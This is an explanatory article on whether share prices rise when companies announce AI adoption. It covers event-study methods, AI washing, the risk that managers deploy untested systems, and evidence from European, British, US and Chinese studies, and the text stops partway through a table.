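# Market rewards for announcing AI adoption and the pressure to deploy before systems are safe

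## What is an announcement return, and how could it hurry an unsafe system into use?

Listed companies regularly tell investors about their plans, increasingly including plans for artificial intelligence (AI). AI-related disclosures in the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, grew by about 700% between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, according to *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026). By 2024 most of that discussion appeared under the heading "Risk Factors", so much of it is cautionary. But companies also announce AI as good news, and if investors like the news, they bid up the share price. Economists call the part of a share's return that general market movements do not explain its abnormal return. An announcement return is the abnormal return around a company's announcement, here one about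 AI.

Such a gain could do harm if it comes when a company announces a product, before there is proof that the product works. Suppose a company sells diagnostic software to hospitals, and its share price will jump on the day it says the tool is live. Its managers then have a reason to make the announcement this quarter rather than wait for a trial that runs until next year. The first step in finding out whether real companies behave this way is to measure the jump.

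### How an event study works

Any share moves every day for reasons that have nothing to do with the company's own news. An event study is the standard way to strip those movements out. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the idea back to a 1933 paper on stock splits and the modern form to the late 1960s. The researcher picks an event and sets an event window around it, usually the day of the announcement and at least the day after, because some companies publish news after the exchange has closed. Then the researcher works out what the share would have returned without the news, most often with a formula called the market model:

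expected return = alpha + beta × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Beta measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both by fitting a straight line to past returns on the share and the market. They use only returns from before the event window (250 trading days in MacKinlay's example), so that the news doesn't affect the estimate of what is normal.

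Suppose a company worth $5 billion announces that it is adopting AI. Its alpha is 0 and its beta is 1.2. On the day of the announcement, the market rises 0.5% and the company's share price rises 1.8%. The expected return is 0 + 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6%, so the abnormal return is 1.8% − 0.6% = 1.2%. The company's value rises by $90 million that day, of which $30 million is explained by the market's rise and $60 million is the abnormal return.

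If the window is longer than a day, the researcher adds up the daily abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. Suppose the market falls 0.5% the next day and the share falls 0.8%. The formula predicts a fall of 0.6%, so the second day's abnormal return is −0.2% and the two-day CAR is 1.0%.

*Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) treats the abnormal return, here worth $60 million, as a direct measure of the unexpected change in shareholders' wealth. Investors who expected the announcement will have bought already, so the price will move little on the day. MacKinlay's data cover 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. When earnings beat the forecast by more than 2.5%, the share gained an average of 0.965% beyond its expected return on the day, but this group had already drifted up by about 1.0% over the previous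 twenty trading days. Something similar may happen with AI. Where every company in an industry is expected to adopt it, the news that one more has done so may add nothing to that company's share price on the day, even if the technology is worth a great deal.

The $60 million figure also assumes that nothing else moved the share price that day, which is a strong assumption for a single company. If the share's unexplained daily movements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, which is MacKinlay's favourable case, the share will beat its expected return by 1.2% or more on about 27 days in every 100, even without news. MacKinlay calculated that, under these conditions, the usual statistical test would detect a true effect of 1% only 8% of the time with one company, but 97% of the time with 60. If the standard deviation is 4%, the detection rate with 60 companies falls to 49%. Many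 shares are more volatile still. Kothari and Warner found that the mean daily standard deviation of US-listed companies between 1990 and 2002 was 5.3%, ranging from 1.4% for the least volatile tenth to 11.8% for the most volatile.

A headline about one company's share price jumping on AI news is very weak evidence that the market rewards AI announcements, and only averages over many announcements are worth debating. Managers see mainly their own company's share price, so they can hardly learn from it whether such a reward exists.

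The other main limit is the length of the window. Kothari and Warner consider short windows quite reliable and long ones much less so. If an event lifts shares by 10% in a single known day, a test on six companies is enough to detect it practically every time. If the same 10% is spread over six months, a test on 200 companies detects it only 65% of the time. Errors in the formula for expected returns also accumulate. They hardly matter over one day, because a typical share's expected daily return is only about 0.05%, but over a year or more they can make a normal return look abnormal. The method is therefore much better at detecting whether a share jumped on AI news than whether the gain lasted.

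AI announcements pose particular problems for event studies. The simplest statistics assume that event windows do not overlap, but they do overlap when AI announcements are in fashion. Forty announcements in one month therefore hold less information than forty spread over ten years. Researchers have corrections for this, but these reduce the power to detect an effect. News about one company can also move other companies' shares. Johannesson and colleagues, economists at the consulting firm Brattle, give the example of a legal plug-in that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, after which shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. Many event studies subtract an industry index's return as well as the market's. If a company's AI news also lifts its rivals' shares, the index rises and the researcher subtracts part of the effect being studied. If the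 news lowers them, the index falls and the gain looks too big.

This calculation doesn't show whether a gain is deserved. Investors may bid up a share because they correctly expect the AI system to earn money, in which case the announcement return is justified. The return becomes a safety problem only through what managers do to obtain it, such as putting a system into use before it is safe.

### AI washing and premature deployment

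Managers who want the gain can get at it dishonestly or hastily, and the two are easy to run together.

AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. According to the Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348* (2024), strong interest in a theme tempts companies to make false or embellished claims "to attract investors". For example, Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, told the public that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies were about to succeed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it claimed. Delphia settled without admitting or denying the findings.

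In 2026 "AI washing" can also mean using AI as an excuse for layoffs. Jose and Chen (2026), in *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*, report such accusations against the airline Qantas, which described 850 job cuts as part of an AI-driven overhaul while it moved some of the work offshore. Only the older meaning, which securities regulators use, bears on announcement returns.

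Premature deployment means putting a system into use before doing the testing that its risks call for. The AI is real in these cases, but nobody yet knows how well it works or how it fails. Several regulators have written down a duty to test first. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires testing of high-risk systems before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. The Canadian regulators want the firms they supervise to satisfy themselves that "robust testing prior to deployment" has taken place.

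How much testing is enough depends on the use. The same Canadian notice calls for different checks on a system that only gathers information for a marketplace than on one that executes trades automatically. Whether a launch was premature therefore depends on what the company knew at the time. Launching an untested system is premature even if it runs for years without an accident, and an accident doesn't show that a thoroughly tested system was launched too early. Accident counts are only a rough measure of haste, but anyone measuring it probably has to use them because companies seldom publish their test records.

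The concern is greatest in high-stakes settings, where an error can cause death, injury, or serious loss of money, liberty or rights. According to the National Law Review's summary, a White House memorandum to federal agencies classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, and requires agencies to test such systems before deployment. The health care uses presumed to be high-impact include diagnosis, treatment, the medically relevant functions of devices and the allocation of care under public insurance, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The memorandum binds agencies, not private companies, so it is useful here mainly as a list of uses where errors are grave.

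Two hypothetical companies sell software for reading X-rays. The first says that AI reads the images, but it actually pays radiologists abroad to read them. This is AI washing, which misleads investors, though patients still get a human reading. The second has a real model, which it has tested on images from a single hospital and now sells to three hundred. It may have told investors nothing false, but it is more likely to miss a tumour. A company can also both mislead investors and sell an undertested model, for instance by telling them that trials have proved the model accurate.

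A rule requiring companies to tell the truth about their AI would stop the first company but not the second, unless the second also had to disclose something about its testing. The rule might even add to the pressure to deploy quickly, since a company could make a false claim of AI use true by rushing out a system.

### The four links

To get from a jump in the share price to a patient with a missed tumour, the argument needs four things to be true:

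1. Investors pay for the announcement, so that the share rises by more than market movements explain.
2. Managers care enough about the share price in the short run to change what they do.
3. They respond by launching systems, and not only by talking about them.
4. They cut safety work in order to launch sooner.

Event studies test only whether investors reward an announcement, and their results are mixed, with many finding no average gain. Kothari and Warner point out that comparing companies is still worthwhile when the average effect is zero, because gains at some may cancel losses at others. But the argument that these rewards hurry deployment would then apply only to the companies that gain, and anyone making it would have to identify those companies in advance.

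If the $60 million gain is real, it could influence a manager who expects to sell shares this year or fears losing their job if the price falls. It should not influence one who will hold the shares for a decade and expects the gain to fade in a month. Finding out how managers respond therefore requires evidence about their pay, tenure and decisions, which share-price data can't replace.

The step from announcing AI to launching it looks weakest in theory, because a launch costs more than an announcement. If investors cannot tell a company that uses AI from one that only says it does, a cynical manager will issue a press release and launch nothing. This is AI washing, and it puts no untested system into use. Managers have reason to launch only if someone checks, whether customers who want to see the product, analysts who ask for revenue from it, or a regulator who punishes false claims.

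A company can hurry a launch without making it unsafe by dropping features, hiring more testers, or starting with a narrow use where mistakes would do little harm. To show that a company cut back on safety work, a researcher needs evidence such as test schedules, recalls or injuries. The researcher then has to show that the stock market contributed, rather than, for example, a rival's launch or an engineer's overconfidence.

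Researchers test each link separately, with different data, and evidence for one link does not support the next. The argument fails if any link fails, and people tend to overestimate the chance that all four hold. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance of holding, and treats the four as independent, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance.

Even if this explanation fails, companies might still test their systems too little. If investors turn out not to reward AI announcements, managers might still rush because they wrongly believe that investors do, and they would be slow to notice the mistake because a single share price is noisy. They might also rush to beat a competitor, or because they think the product is ready. But in those cases the stock market reward would not be the cause, so shrinking it would not make anyone test for longer.

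## Do share prices rise when companies announce that they are adopting AI?

On average, share prices barely move. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026) examined the largest sample, 526 AI-related announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 share index. The average abnormal return over a three-day window was −0.176%. At that rate, the $5 billion company in the earlier example would have lost about $9 million instead of gaining $60 million.

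The British result is even closer to zero. Kurter and Bhatti (2025), in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, studied 138 announcements by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London exchange. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.114%, too small to distinguish from chance. If the shares' unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2%, an average over 138 announcements is uncertain by about a third of a percentage point either way. The true effect could then be anywhere from a loss of 0.2% to a gain of 0.4%, but a gain of 1% is very unlikely.

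The largest fall comes from an older sample. *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value* (Lui, Lee and Ngai, 2022) found that shares fell by an average of 1.77% on the day of the announcement, and by more if the company was outside manufacturing, had weak information technology or had a low credit rating. Big technology projects are riskier for companies like these, so investors may have been reacting to the cost. But the journal accepted the paper in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and changed what investors expect of AI, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The larger European sample shows a fall only a tenth as big.

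Another sample from before ChatGPT points the other way. In *The impact of artificial intelligence adoption for business-to-business marketing on shareholder reaction*, Zhan, Xiong and colleagues (2024) matched 87 US-listed companies that used AI in marketing to other businesses with 87 that had not adopted it but looked equally likely to, judging by their size, profitability, debt, research spending and similar features. Over the day before the announcement and the day itself, the adopters' returns were about 0.9 percentage points higher (converted from the standardised units in the paper). Since the average return across both groups was 0.3%, the adopters gained roughly 0.7% and the others lost a little.

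This is the best evidence for a reward among large samples of US companies, but it concerns one narrow use of AI. Some of the companies were also selling AI as well as adopting it. For example, the advertising company Rocket Fuel offered clients AI to improve the return on their marketing, which investors could reasonably treat as news about sales.

Companies also see no gain, on average, when they announce new products containing AI. Between 2009 and 2018, large US companies outside the software industry announced 341 new products or services containing AI. Their average CAR over the five days centred on each announcement was −0.01%.

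For announcements in 2025, the most direct evidence comes from two student theses. *Pengaruh Pengumuman Investasi Artificial Intelligence Terhadap Nilai Pasar Perusahaan* (Cahyadhi, 2026), a thesis at Universitas Gadjah Mada, found no significant average effect in Indonesia. *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market* (Chen, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, found a large average gain in mainland China, 4.4% over the announcement day and the next five trading days. The median gain was only 0.5%, so a minority of companies with very big gains produced most of the average.

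| Study | Companies | Years | Announcements | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lui and colleagues | 62 listed companies, US | Before 2021 | 119 | −1.77% on the day |
| Zhan and colleagues | US-listed, AI in business marketing | 2011–2020 | 87, plus 87 matched companies | About 0.9 points above matched companies, two days |
| Keil and colleagues | STOXX Europe 600 | 2015–2024 | 526 | −0.176%, three days |
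| Kurter and Bhatti | 53 companies in the FTSE 100 | 2019–2023 | 138 | 0.114% on the day, not significant |
| Cahyadhi (student thesis) | Listed in Indonesia | 2019–2025 | 107 | Not significant |
| Chen (student thesis) | Listed in mainland China | February–August 2025 | 104 | 4.4%, six days (median 0.5%) |

### Why the results differ

Keil and colleagues found that investors in Europe reacted less negatively to announcements after ChatGPT's release than before it, but this doesn't establish that European companies now gain from them. The large US samples of adoption and product announcements end in 2020 or earlier, so the evidence is oldest for the country with the most valuable AI companies.

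*A trillion dollars race* (Pietrzak, 2025) examines reports mentioning ChatGPT that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between January and May 2023. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, 23 of the 59 reports came with a statistically significant abnormal return on the same day or the next. Chance alone would have produced about six, at the usual 5% threshold on each of the two days, so something in these reports did move share prices.

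The filings often did not contain good news about adoption. Shares in Chegg, an online study-help company, fell the most, losing 25% after its February report and 50% after it warned in May about ChatGPT's impact. Companies also use these filings to publish quarterly results, which can move share prices whether or not the text mentions a chatbot. Mirova counts only 12 positive reports, and even among those, shares rose in some industries and fell in others. Pietrzak's finding that information technology companies consistently benefited is plausible, but it depends on a handful of companies.

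Company size probably matters more than the averages suggest. Kurter and Bhatti found that larger companies in the FTSE 100 did worse than smaller ones, and Chen found larger gains at smaller Chinese companies. One reason to expect this is that a project worth $10 million adds 1% to the value of a company worth $1 billion, but only 0.01% to one worth $100 billion, which is too little for an event study to detect. The companies behind the 341 product announcements were worth $110 billion on average. Most of the samples come from indices of large companies, so these studies could easily miss a reward that went mainly to small ones.

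The Chinese market may also be fundamentally different from others. Chen notes that individual investors are especially prominent there and that stories about AI are unusually influential. Announcements were rare before February 2025 and then suddenly multiplied, so a gain in those months may reflect that boom more than what a company can expect in an ordinary year.

The purpose of the AI also makes some difference, though the findings are hard to combine. *Artificial intelligence investment announcements and stock prices* (Laviola, Renzi and colleagues, 2025) found gains when the motive was economic and the investment concerned people inside the company. Investments with social motives and outside stakeholders drew both gains and losses. Zhan and colleagues found a stronger effect in industries with unpredictable sales and a weaker one at companies with many business customers. *Stock Reactions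 to Cybersecurity Product Introductions* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that launches of security products lowered share prices modestly on average, but that AI-driven ones did better. The word "AI" may therefore improve investors' reaction to an announcement they would otherwise dislike, without making the share price rise overall.

I would not put much weight on any one of these subgroup results, because a researcher who sorts a hundred announcements by industry, credit rating, purpose and type of AI will find some differences by luck. On credit ratings, Lui and colleagues found that companies with low ratings suffered more, while Kurter and Bhatti found significant losses at companies with high ratings. Both could be true, in different countries and years, but nobody could have predicted the second result from the first. *How Does the Stock Market View Firms' AI-Related Initiatives?*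 (Park, 2025) reports preliminary results in which reactions again varied, with timing and competition.

### Concrete plans and vague mentions

Investors seem to care how specific an announcement is. In Keil and colleagues' sample, reactions were less negative when the company named the technology it was using or brought in a specialist AI partner. References to the EU's AI Act made no significant difference, so there is no sign that European investors reward mentions of safety regulation. They may still dislike bolder announcements that leave out safety, since shareholders have reacted negatively when a company listed several types of AI at once and did not discuss the risks.

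The most detailed work on the concreteness of AI plans uses annual reports rather than press releases. In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues (2025) searched the business descriptions of 2,615 US companies from 2005 to 2018 for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". Two people classified each mention as actionable if it set out a detailed plan for using the technology, speculative if the plan was vague, or irrelevant if it had little to do with the company's own business. A third person settled disagreements.

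Basnet and colleagues then looked at how Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, changed over the following year. When companies introduced a concrete AI plan for the first time, their Tobin's Q rose about 5.5% relative to what their own history and the general trend would predict. The estimates were 2.1% for speculative mentions and 4.7% for irrelevant ones, neither statistically significant. They conclude that investors can tell real plans from opportunistic talk.

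Their data support the conclusion that companies with concrete plans gained value, but not that companies with irrelevant mentions gained less. When they include companies that upgraded an earlier vague mention to a concrete plan, the estimate for concrete plans is 4.7%, the same as for irrelevant mentions. Only the estimate for concrete plans is statistically significant. But there were 202 concrete plans and only 79 irrelevant mentions, and a smaller group gives a less precise estimate.

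Basnet and colleagues also ran an ordinary event study on the three days around the filing and found no effect, so the gain is not an announcement return. Investors may have already read the news elsewhere, since an annual report is seldom the first place a company mentions a new project. Or something else may have raised the companies' value during the year. Companies with concrete plans went on to spend more on research and development, by about 3.4% of their assets before adjusting for past spending, and investors may have been responding to that. Profitability didn't measurably change. Sales per employee improved two to four years later, but only at companies that backed the plan with research spending, and the evidence for that is weak.

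The filings provide little evidence that announcing AI adoption lifts a company's share price within the quarter. They are more consistent with investors gradually raising their valuations of companies that are visibly investing in AI. The sample also ends four years before ChatGPT's release, when a concrete AI plan was rare enough to set a company apart.

### What the averages can miss

Companies choose whether and when to announce, and this can bias the average in either direction. A company that expects investors to react badly can keep quiet, which raises the observed average above what a typical company would get. A company with poor sales may announce AI plans to draw attention away from them, which lowers the average. The matching used by Zhan and colleagues removes differences in size or profitability, but not in what managers privately know. For the 341 product announcements, a statistical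 correction for this kind of selection made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring.

Other news on the same day is easier to deal with. Chen dropped every announcement within seven days of the company's latest financial report. This removes the most common source of confusion, but a new contract or a takeover rumour could still affect the share price.

A more serious problem is that investors revalued many companies before those companies had announced anything. Schubert and colleagues (2025) used 19,265 tasks that US workers perform to estimate how much of each company's work was exposed to generative AI, which produces text and images. Companies with more exposed workforces rose in value when ChatGPT came out. According to Mirova's summary of the research, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 0.45% a day for ten trading days, or about 4.5% in total.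 A smaller revaluation followed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that anyone could use and adapt. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that US companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure.

Those gains came from another company's product, so part of the value was already in the share price by the time one of these companies announced its own chatbot. Even very large deals may not move share prices. *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada) found that Microsoft's shares did not respond significantly to its investments in OpenAI, one of which was worth $1 billion and another several billion.

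A company can have a large incentive to announce that it is adopting AI even if its share price barely rises when it does, because investors may already expect the news. Suppose that adopting AI would make the $5 billion company worth $50 million more, and that investors already think it 80% likely to do so. The share price then includes $40 million of the gain. When the company announces its plan, its value rises by the remaining $10 million, or 0.2%, which would be hard to detect in an event study. If the company said instead that it had decided against AI, its value would fall by $40 million. The difference between the two announcements is $50 million, five times the rise that follows the announcement of adoption.

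Event studies are poor at detecting whether investors penalize companies for not adopting AI. Few companies announce that they are not adopting it, and any loss would more likely come slowly, as investors gave up waiting. Basnet and colleagues did find that companies without concrete AI plans lost value relative to competitors that had published such plans. This is consistent with a penalty for silence, but a simpler explanation is that the competitors were pulling ahead, so the finding is only weak evidence of a penalty.

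A company's news can also distort the benchmark by moving its rivals' shares. Johannesson and colleagues give two examples from outside AI. When Intel announced delays to its next chips in July 2020, shares in its rival AMD rose. When US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose along with Biogen's.

AI news often moves the shares of many companies at once. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of leading AI models and finds that shares with high sensitivity to AI use beat those with low sensitivity in the days around each release. If a company announces its AI plans in the same week as a release, the announcement may get credit for a rise that would have happened anyway. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving the affected competitors out of the index, using only the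 broad market as a benchmark, or looking at price movements within the day.

For most adopters the distortion is probably small. A retailer's new stock-control software will not move the FTSE 100 or even the shares of other retailers. The problem is greatest for companies that supply AI, and for announcements that cluster during a boom. Chen's results show how much the choice of benchmark can matter in a boom. Over the announcement day and the next twenty trading days, the average gain was 4.1% and statistically significant when Chen allowed only for market movements. When Chen also allowed for the tendency of shares in small companies, and of shares in cheaply priced companies, to move together, the gain fell to 2.3% and was no longer statistically significant.

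### How widely reactions vary

An average of zero could mean that announcements don't affect share prices, or that large gains and losses cancel out. The 341 product announcements seem at first to show gains and losses cancelling out. Shares rose after 173 of them and fell after 168, and the five-day returns had a standard deviation of 3.1%. In 2018, Ford's shares fell 4.7% when it announced work on driverless delivery vehicles. Eight months later, General Motors' shares rose 4.6% on a very similar announcement.

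But shares vary nearly that much without any news. The least volatile tenth of US shares in Kothari and Warner's data had a daily standard deviation of 1.4%, which comes to 3.1% over five days if each day's movement is independent of the last. Ordinary fluctuation could therefore account for nearly all of the spread. With returns that scattered, a movement as large as Ford's or General Motors' will follow about one announcement in seven, even if investors ignore it.

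A little of the variation is predictable. Companies whose marketing executives were numerous, senior and well paid did better, presumably because investors trusted them to sell the product. The gap between companies with powerful and weak marketing departments was about 0.72 percentage points, or some $790 million for a company of average size in that sample. The gap was wider when the product was ready for sale than when it was still being planned. Investors therefore seem to have valued a launch more than a plan from companies with strong marketing, which could reward haste. The data do not cover whether the products were safe.

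In China, returns vary much more and are skewed towards gains. A quarter of the companies in Chen's sample lost 2.5% or more over the six days, and a quarter gained 6.8% or more. A $5 billion company would have gained $220 million with the average return, but only $25 million with the median return. All 104 announcements fell within seven months, so the six-day periods overlap, which weakens this evidence.

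When a large European or British company announces that it is adopting AI, the best estimate of the average return is within a few tenths of a percent of zero. Individual returns vary by a few percent in either direction, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The large US samples show similar results for new products, but they are too old to establish how investors react now. Substantial gains are most plausible for smaller companies during a boom, though even then the typical company gains little and a few gain a great deal.

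## Does the market pay for words without investment, and do the gains last?

Talk about AI alone seems to raise a company's stock price slightly, but the gain seems to disappear within a year. Studies of press releases are poorly suited to showing this, because most end a few days after the announcement and seldom check whether the company did what it announced. Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, compared what managers say about AI ("AI talk") with the AI staff their companies employ ("AI walk").

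*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) exists in two versions. The full draft, from July 2025, counts talk about AI investment already under way. Li's newer summary, a poster for a 2026 conference, counts talk about future plans instead. The summary has the current results, but the draft explains the methods more fully.

### Measuring talk and investment

Both versions cover 721 listed US companies and 20,135 company-quarters between 2016 and mid-2024. Li left out technology companies, because they sell AI as well as use it, and companies with fewer than 100 employee profiles, because their staff data would be too limited. Companies whose managers never talked about AI are also missing.

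The measure of talk comes from earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which managers present results to investors and analysts. The draft uses only the managers' prepared remarks, since analysts' questions steer the rest of the call. For each year, a program works out from the transcripts which 100 terms managers use most nearly as they use "AI", so the list changes as the vocabulary does. Terms for generative AI become prominent in 2023. A large language model then reads the passages containing these terms and keeps those about developing AI in-house. In the draft, the score for each call is:

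AI talk = 100 × (sum of each term's occurrences × its similarity to "AI") ÷ total words

AI walk is the percentage of a company's jobs that involve AI, according to résumé data from the company Revelio Labs:

AI walk = 100 × AI-related positions ÷ all positions with descriptions in the previous quarter

Li reports results per standard deviation, which is a large step in the draft's data. At least three-quarters of company-quarters contain no talk that counts, and one standard deviation is slightly more than the score at the 95th percentile. One standard deviation more talk is roughly the difference between a call that never mentions in-house AI and one of the most AI-heavy 5%. For walk, one standard deviation is 1.2% of positions, while the average company has 0.4%. To rise by one standard deviation, an average company with 10,000 positions would have to go from about 40 AI jobs to about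 160.

### The gain and its reversal

In the summary, one standard deviation more talk is associated with a CAR 0.2 percentage points higher over the three days around the call, or $10 million for the $5 billion company. An effect this small would be too small to detect in the British sample of 138 announcements, so it doesn't contradict the near-zero averages for press releases. It is also small compared with the effect of ordinary financial news. In the draft, an earnings surprise of one standard deviation moved share prices by about 1.0%.

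Having more AI staff had no immediate effect on the share price, but the pattern reverses over longer periods. Li measures longer-term performance with the buy-and-hold abnormal return, which is what an investor would have earned by holding the share throughout, minus the market's return over the same period. Within a year, the return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in talk falls to −1.9%, a loss of $95 million for the $5 billion company. A one-standard-deviation increase in walk is associated with a gain of 9.3% over twelve months, or $465 million.

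| | July 2025 draft | 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Talk that counts | In-house AI investment under way | Plans for in-house AI investment |
| Three-day return, per standard deviation of talk | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Return after about a year, per standard deviation of talk | 1.4%, or −1.2% if the company had no AI staff in the next four quarters | −1.9% |
| Return after about a year, per standard deviation of walk | 25% | 9.3% |

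The two versions give matching results for the first three days but differ after that. In the draft, talk is still associated with a gain a year later, except at companies with no AI staff. In the summary, talk in general is eventually associated with a loss. The change of definition may explain this difference, since managers can drop a plan more easily than an investment they have already made. But the estimate for AI staff also fell by more than half between versions, so the direction of these long-run results is more reliable than their size.

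Even the three-day return may have another explanation, because managers hold earnings calls when they publish quarterly results and investors react to everything they learn that day. Li controls for the earnings surprise, profitability and other financial measures, and compares each company with itself in other quarters, but this does not account for everything managers say about the future. A manager who expects strong orders will probably sound confident about sales and also have money to spend on AI, so investors may be reacting to the expected orders.

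The 9.3% also doesn't prove that hiring AI specialists makes a company more valuable, because managers hire when they expect business to go well. An investor couldn't simply have earned the 9.3% by buying shares in companies that were hiring, because in the draft Li compares each company with its own average over the whole period, which nobody knew at the time.

It is harder to tell whether investors reward empty talk about AI than whether they reward AI talk in general. The draft estimates the three-day reward at 0.25% for all AI talk and 0.13% for talk by companies with no AI staff in the following four quarters. That difference could easily be due to chance, so investors may have rewarded both groups equally or given the second group nothing. They could hardly have known on the day a company talked about AI whether it would hire AI staff.

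Specialist investors seem better than most at telling companies that invest in AI from those that only talk about it. In the draft, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds that focus on AI were more likely to hold companies with more AI staff, but hardly more likely to hold companies that talked about AI without having the staff. The same pattern was less clear among investment funds in general.

According to the summary, the market rewards AI talk about seven times as much on earnings calls held in the week before a share sale as it does at other times, and managers talk much more about AI on those calls without any increase in AI staff. Seven times 0.2% is 1.4%, or $70 million for the $5 billion company. If the company sells $500 million of new shares at a price 1.4% higher, it raises $7 million more. It keeps that money even if the price falls back a month later, and the buyers of the new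 shares bear the loss.

This is the most suspicious of Li's findings, but it also has an innocent explanation. Some companies sell shares to pay for AI projects, and they would naturally describe the projects before hiring for them. Calls so close to a share sale are also presumably rare, which would make the figure of seven imprecise.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, find a bigger gain and a bigger fall in China. They studied about 2,300 companies listed on the mainland, excluding finance and information technology services, from 2018 to mid-2025. They score talk by counting AI terms in company reports, and raise the count, at most doubling it, when an image-reading AI model judges that investor slides oversell the technology. They measure investment with an index of patents, spending on software and data, and the share of pay that goes to research staff.

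Companies that talked about AI one standard deviation more had returns about 1.25% higher around their earnings announcements. After 180 days, talk alone no longer had a significant effect. But at companies that talked a lot and then invested little, the 180-day return associated with each extra standard deviation of talk was 7.4 percentage points lower than at other companies. Funds with high turnover bought shares in companies that talked a lot, while long-term funds sold shares in those that talked without investing.

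The short-run gain fits the larger announcement returns that Chen found in China in 2025. The 7.4-point fall is less convincing because Wen and Guo identify low-investing companies by their investment over the four quarters after the talk, which overlaps with the 180 days in which they measure the return. Suppose a manufacturer announces an AI programme in good faith and then loses its largest customer. It cuts research spending and its share price falls, so it is counted as a company whose talk was empty and whose investors realised it. Li's draft has the same weakness where it identifies companies with no AI staff in the following four quarters.

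Wen and Guo also classify 12.4% of company-quarters as AI washing, but that figure follows mostly from their definition. A company qualifies if its talk about AI is in the top 30% of its industry and its later investment is in the bottom half. If talk and investment were unrelated, 15% would qualify. Their investment index doesn't measure only AI investment, since it would rise if a drug maker hired more chemists. The paper is also inconsistent about timing. Its "three-day" return covers three days on either side of the announcement, but its hypothesis places the gain three to six months after disclosure. The paper supports Li on the general pattern, but its numbers are weak evidence.

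Another study of earnings calls, *Speculation in the Age of AI*, ranks companies by AI keywords and by actual AI efforts, and treats the gap between the two rankings as AI washing. It finds that investors overvalue companies with a large gap for about three quarters. Estimates of when the correction comes therefore range from six months to a year, though timing over periods this long can only be approximate.

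### Using AI without hiring anyone

Talk about AI would at least be informative if the companies doing it later hired AI staff. But when Li compares each company with itself over time, more talk is not followed by more AI staff at any point in the next two years, although it was before 2019. Companies that talk more about AI do build up more AI staff than those that talk less, but they are mostly large, established companies that do more of everything.

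Li also counts 246 incidents in which managers talked about AI plans and the company then did no AI hiring for two years. They are most common in manufacturing and at smaller companies with less capital equipment. Because Li needs two years of later data, the count stops with calls in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't measure how common empty talk became in the boom that followed. If the company-quarters are spread evenly over time, the incidents make up less than 2% of those up to mid-2022.

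A company can use AI without employing anyone to build it. A retailer that rents a fraud-detection system from a supplier may be telling investors the truth about its AI use, even though its staff records show no sign of it. Li anticipates this problem, so in the draft the language model drops any passage in which the company outsources AI or works with a partner, as well as any investment that doesn't require AI skills from employees. The summary likewise keeps only talk about in-house development.

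This helps only when managers mention the supplier. A manager who says "we are building AI into our warehouses" may mean software that another company wrote. A company that planned in 2021 to build its own chatbot could also have had good reason to rent one in 2023 instead, and the change would be counted as a broken promise in Li's data. As AI became easier to rent, the link between honest talk and hiring would have weakened, which could explain part of the gap that opened after 2019. Manufacturers and small companies, where Li finds most of the incidents, also seem especially likely to buy AI ready-made.

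Li's checks on the measure don't settle this. Companies with more AI staff went on to file more AI patents, and more valuable ones, while talk predicted slightly fewer. When Li counted only employees who had invented something in an AI patent, talk was again not followed by hiring. Both checks confirm that AI walk measures the building of AI. But a company that only uses AI doesn't need patents or inventors, so neither check can distinguish it from one that does nothing.

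The difference matters for safety because a company that uses a supplier's system without a specialist on staff may have nobody able to judge whether the system is ready. In Li's data, such a company can look the same as one that does nothing.

The abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race* points out that competition may also lead companies to understate their AI investments, to avoid giving rivals useful information. Some companies that have many AI staff but say little about AI may be staying quiet for this reason. That would help explain why AI staff have no immediate effect on the share price, since investors can't react to investments they haven't noticed.

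### What the extra words describe

Companies' official filings allow a test that doesn't depend on hiring. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) collected 26,279 passages about AI from the annual, quarterly and current reports of companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025. A passage counts as describing actual use only if it names an AI technology and its purpose, and states that the company itself already uses it. "We use machine learning to route customer requests" would count, but a plan to develop such a system would not.

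A language model sorted the passages, but it missed almost half of those that described actual use. Karasan corrected the totals with a sample of 1,000 passages that a human annotator had classified, with some help from AI in reviewing them. The results compare the six years to 2022 with the three years after it:

| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3-fold |
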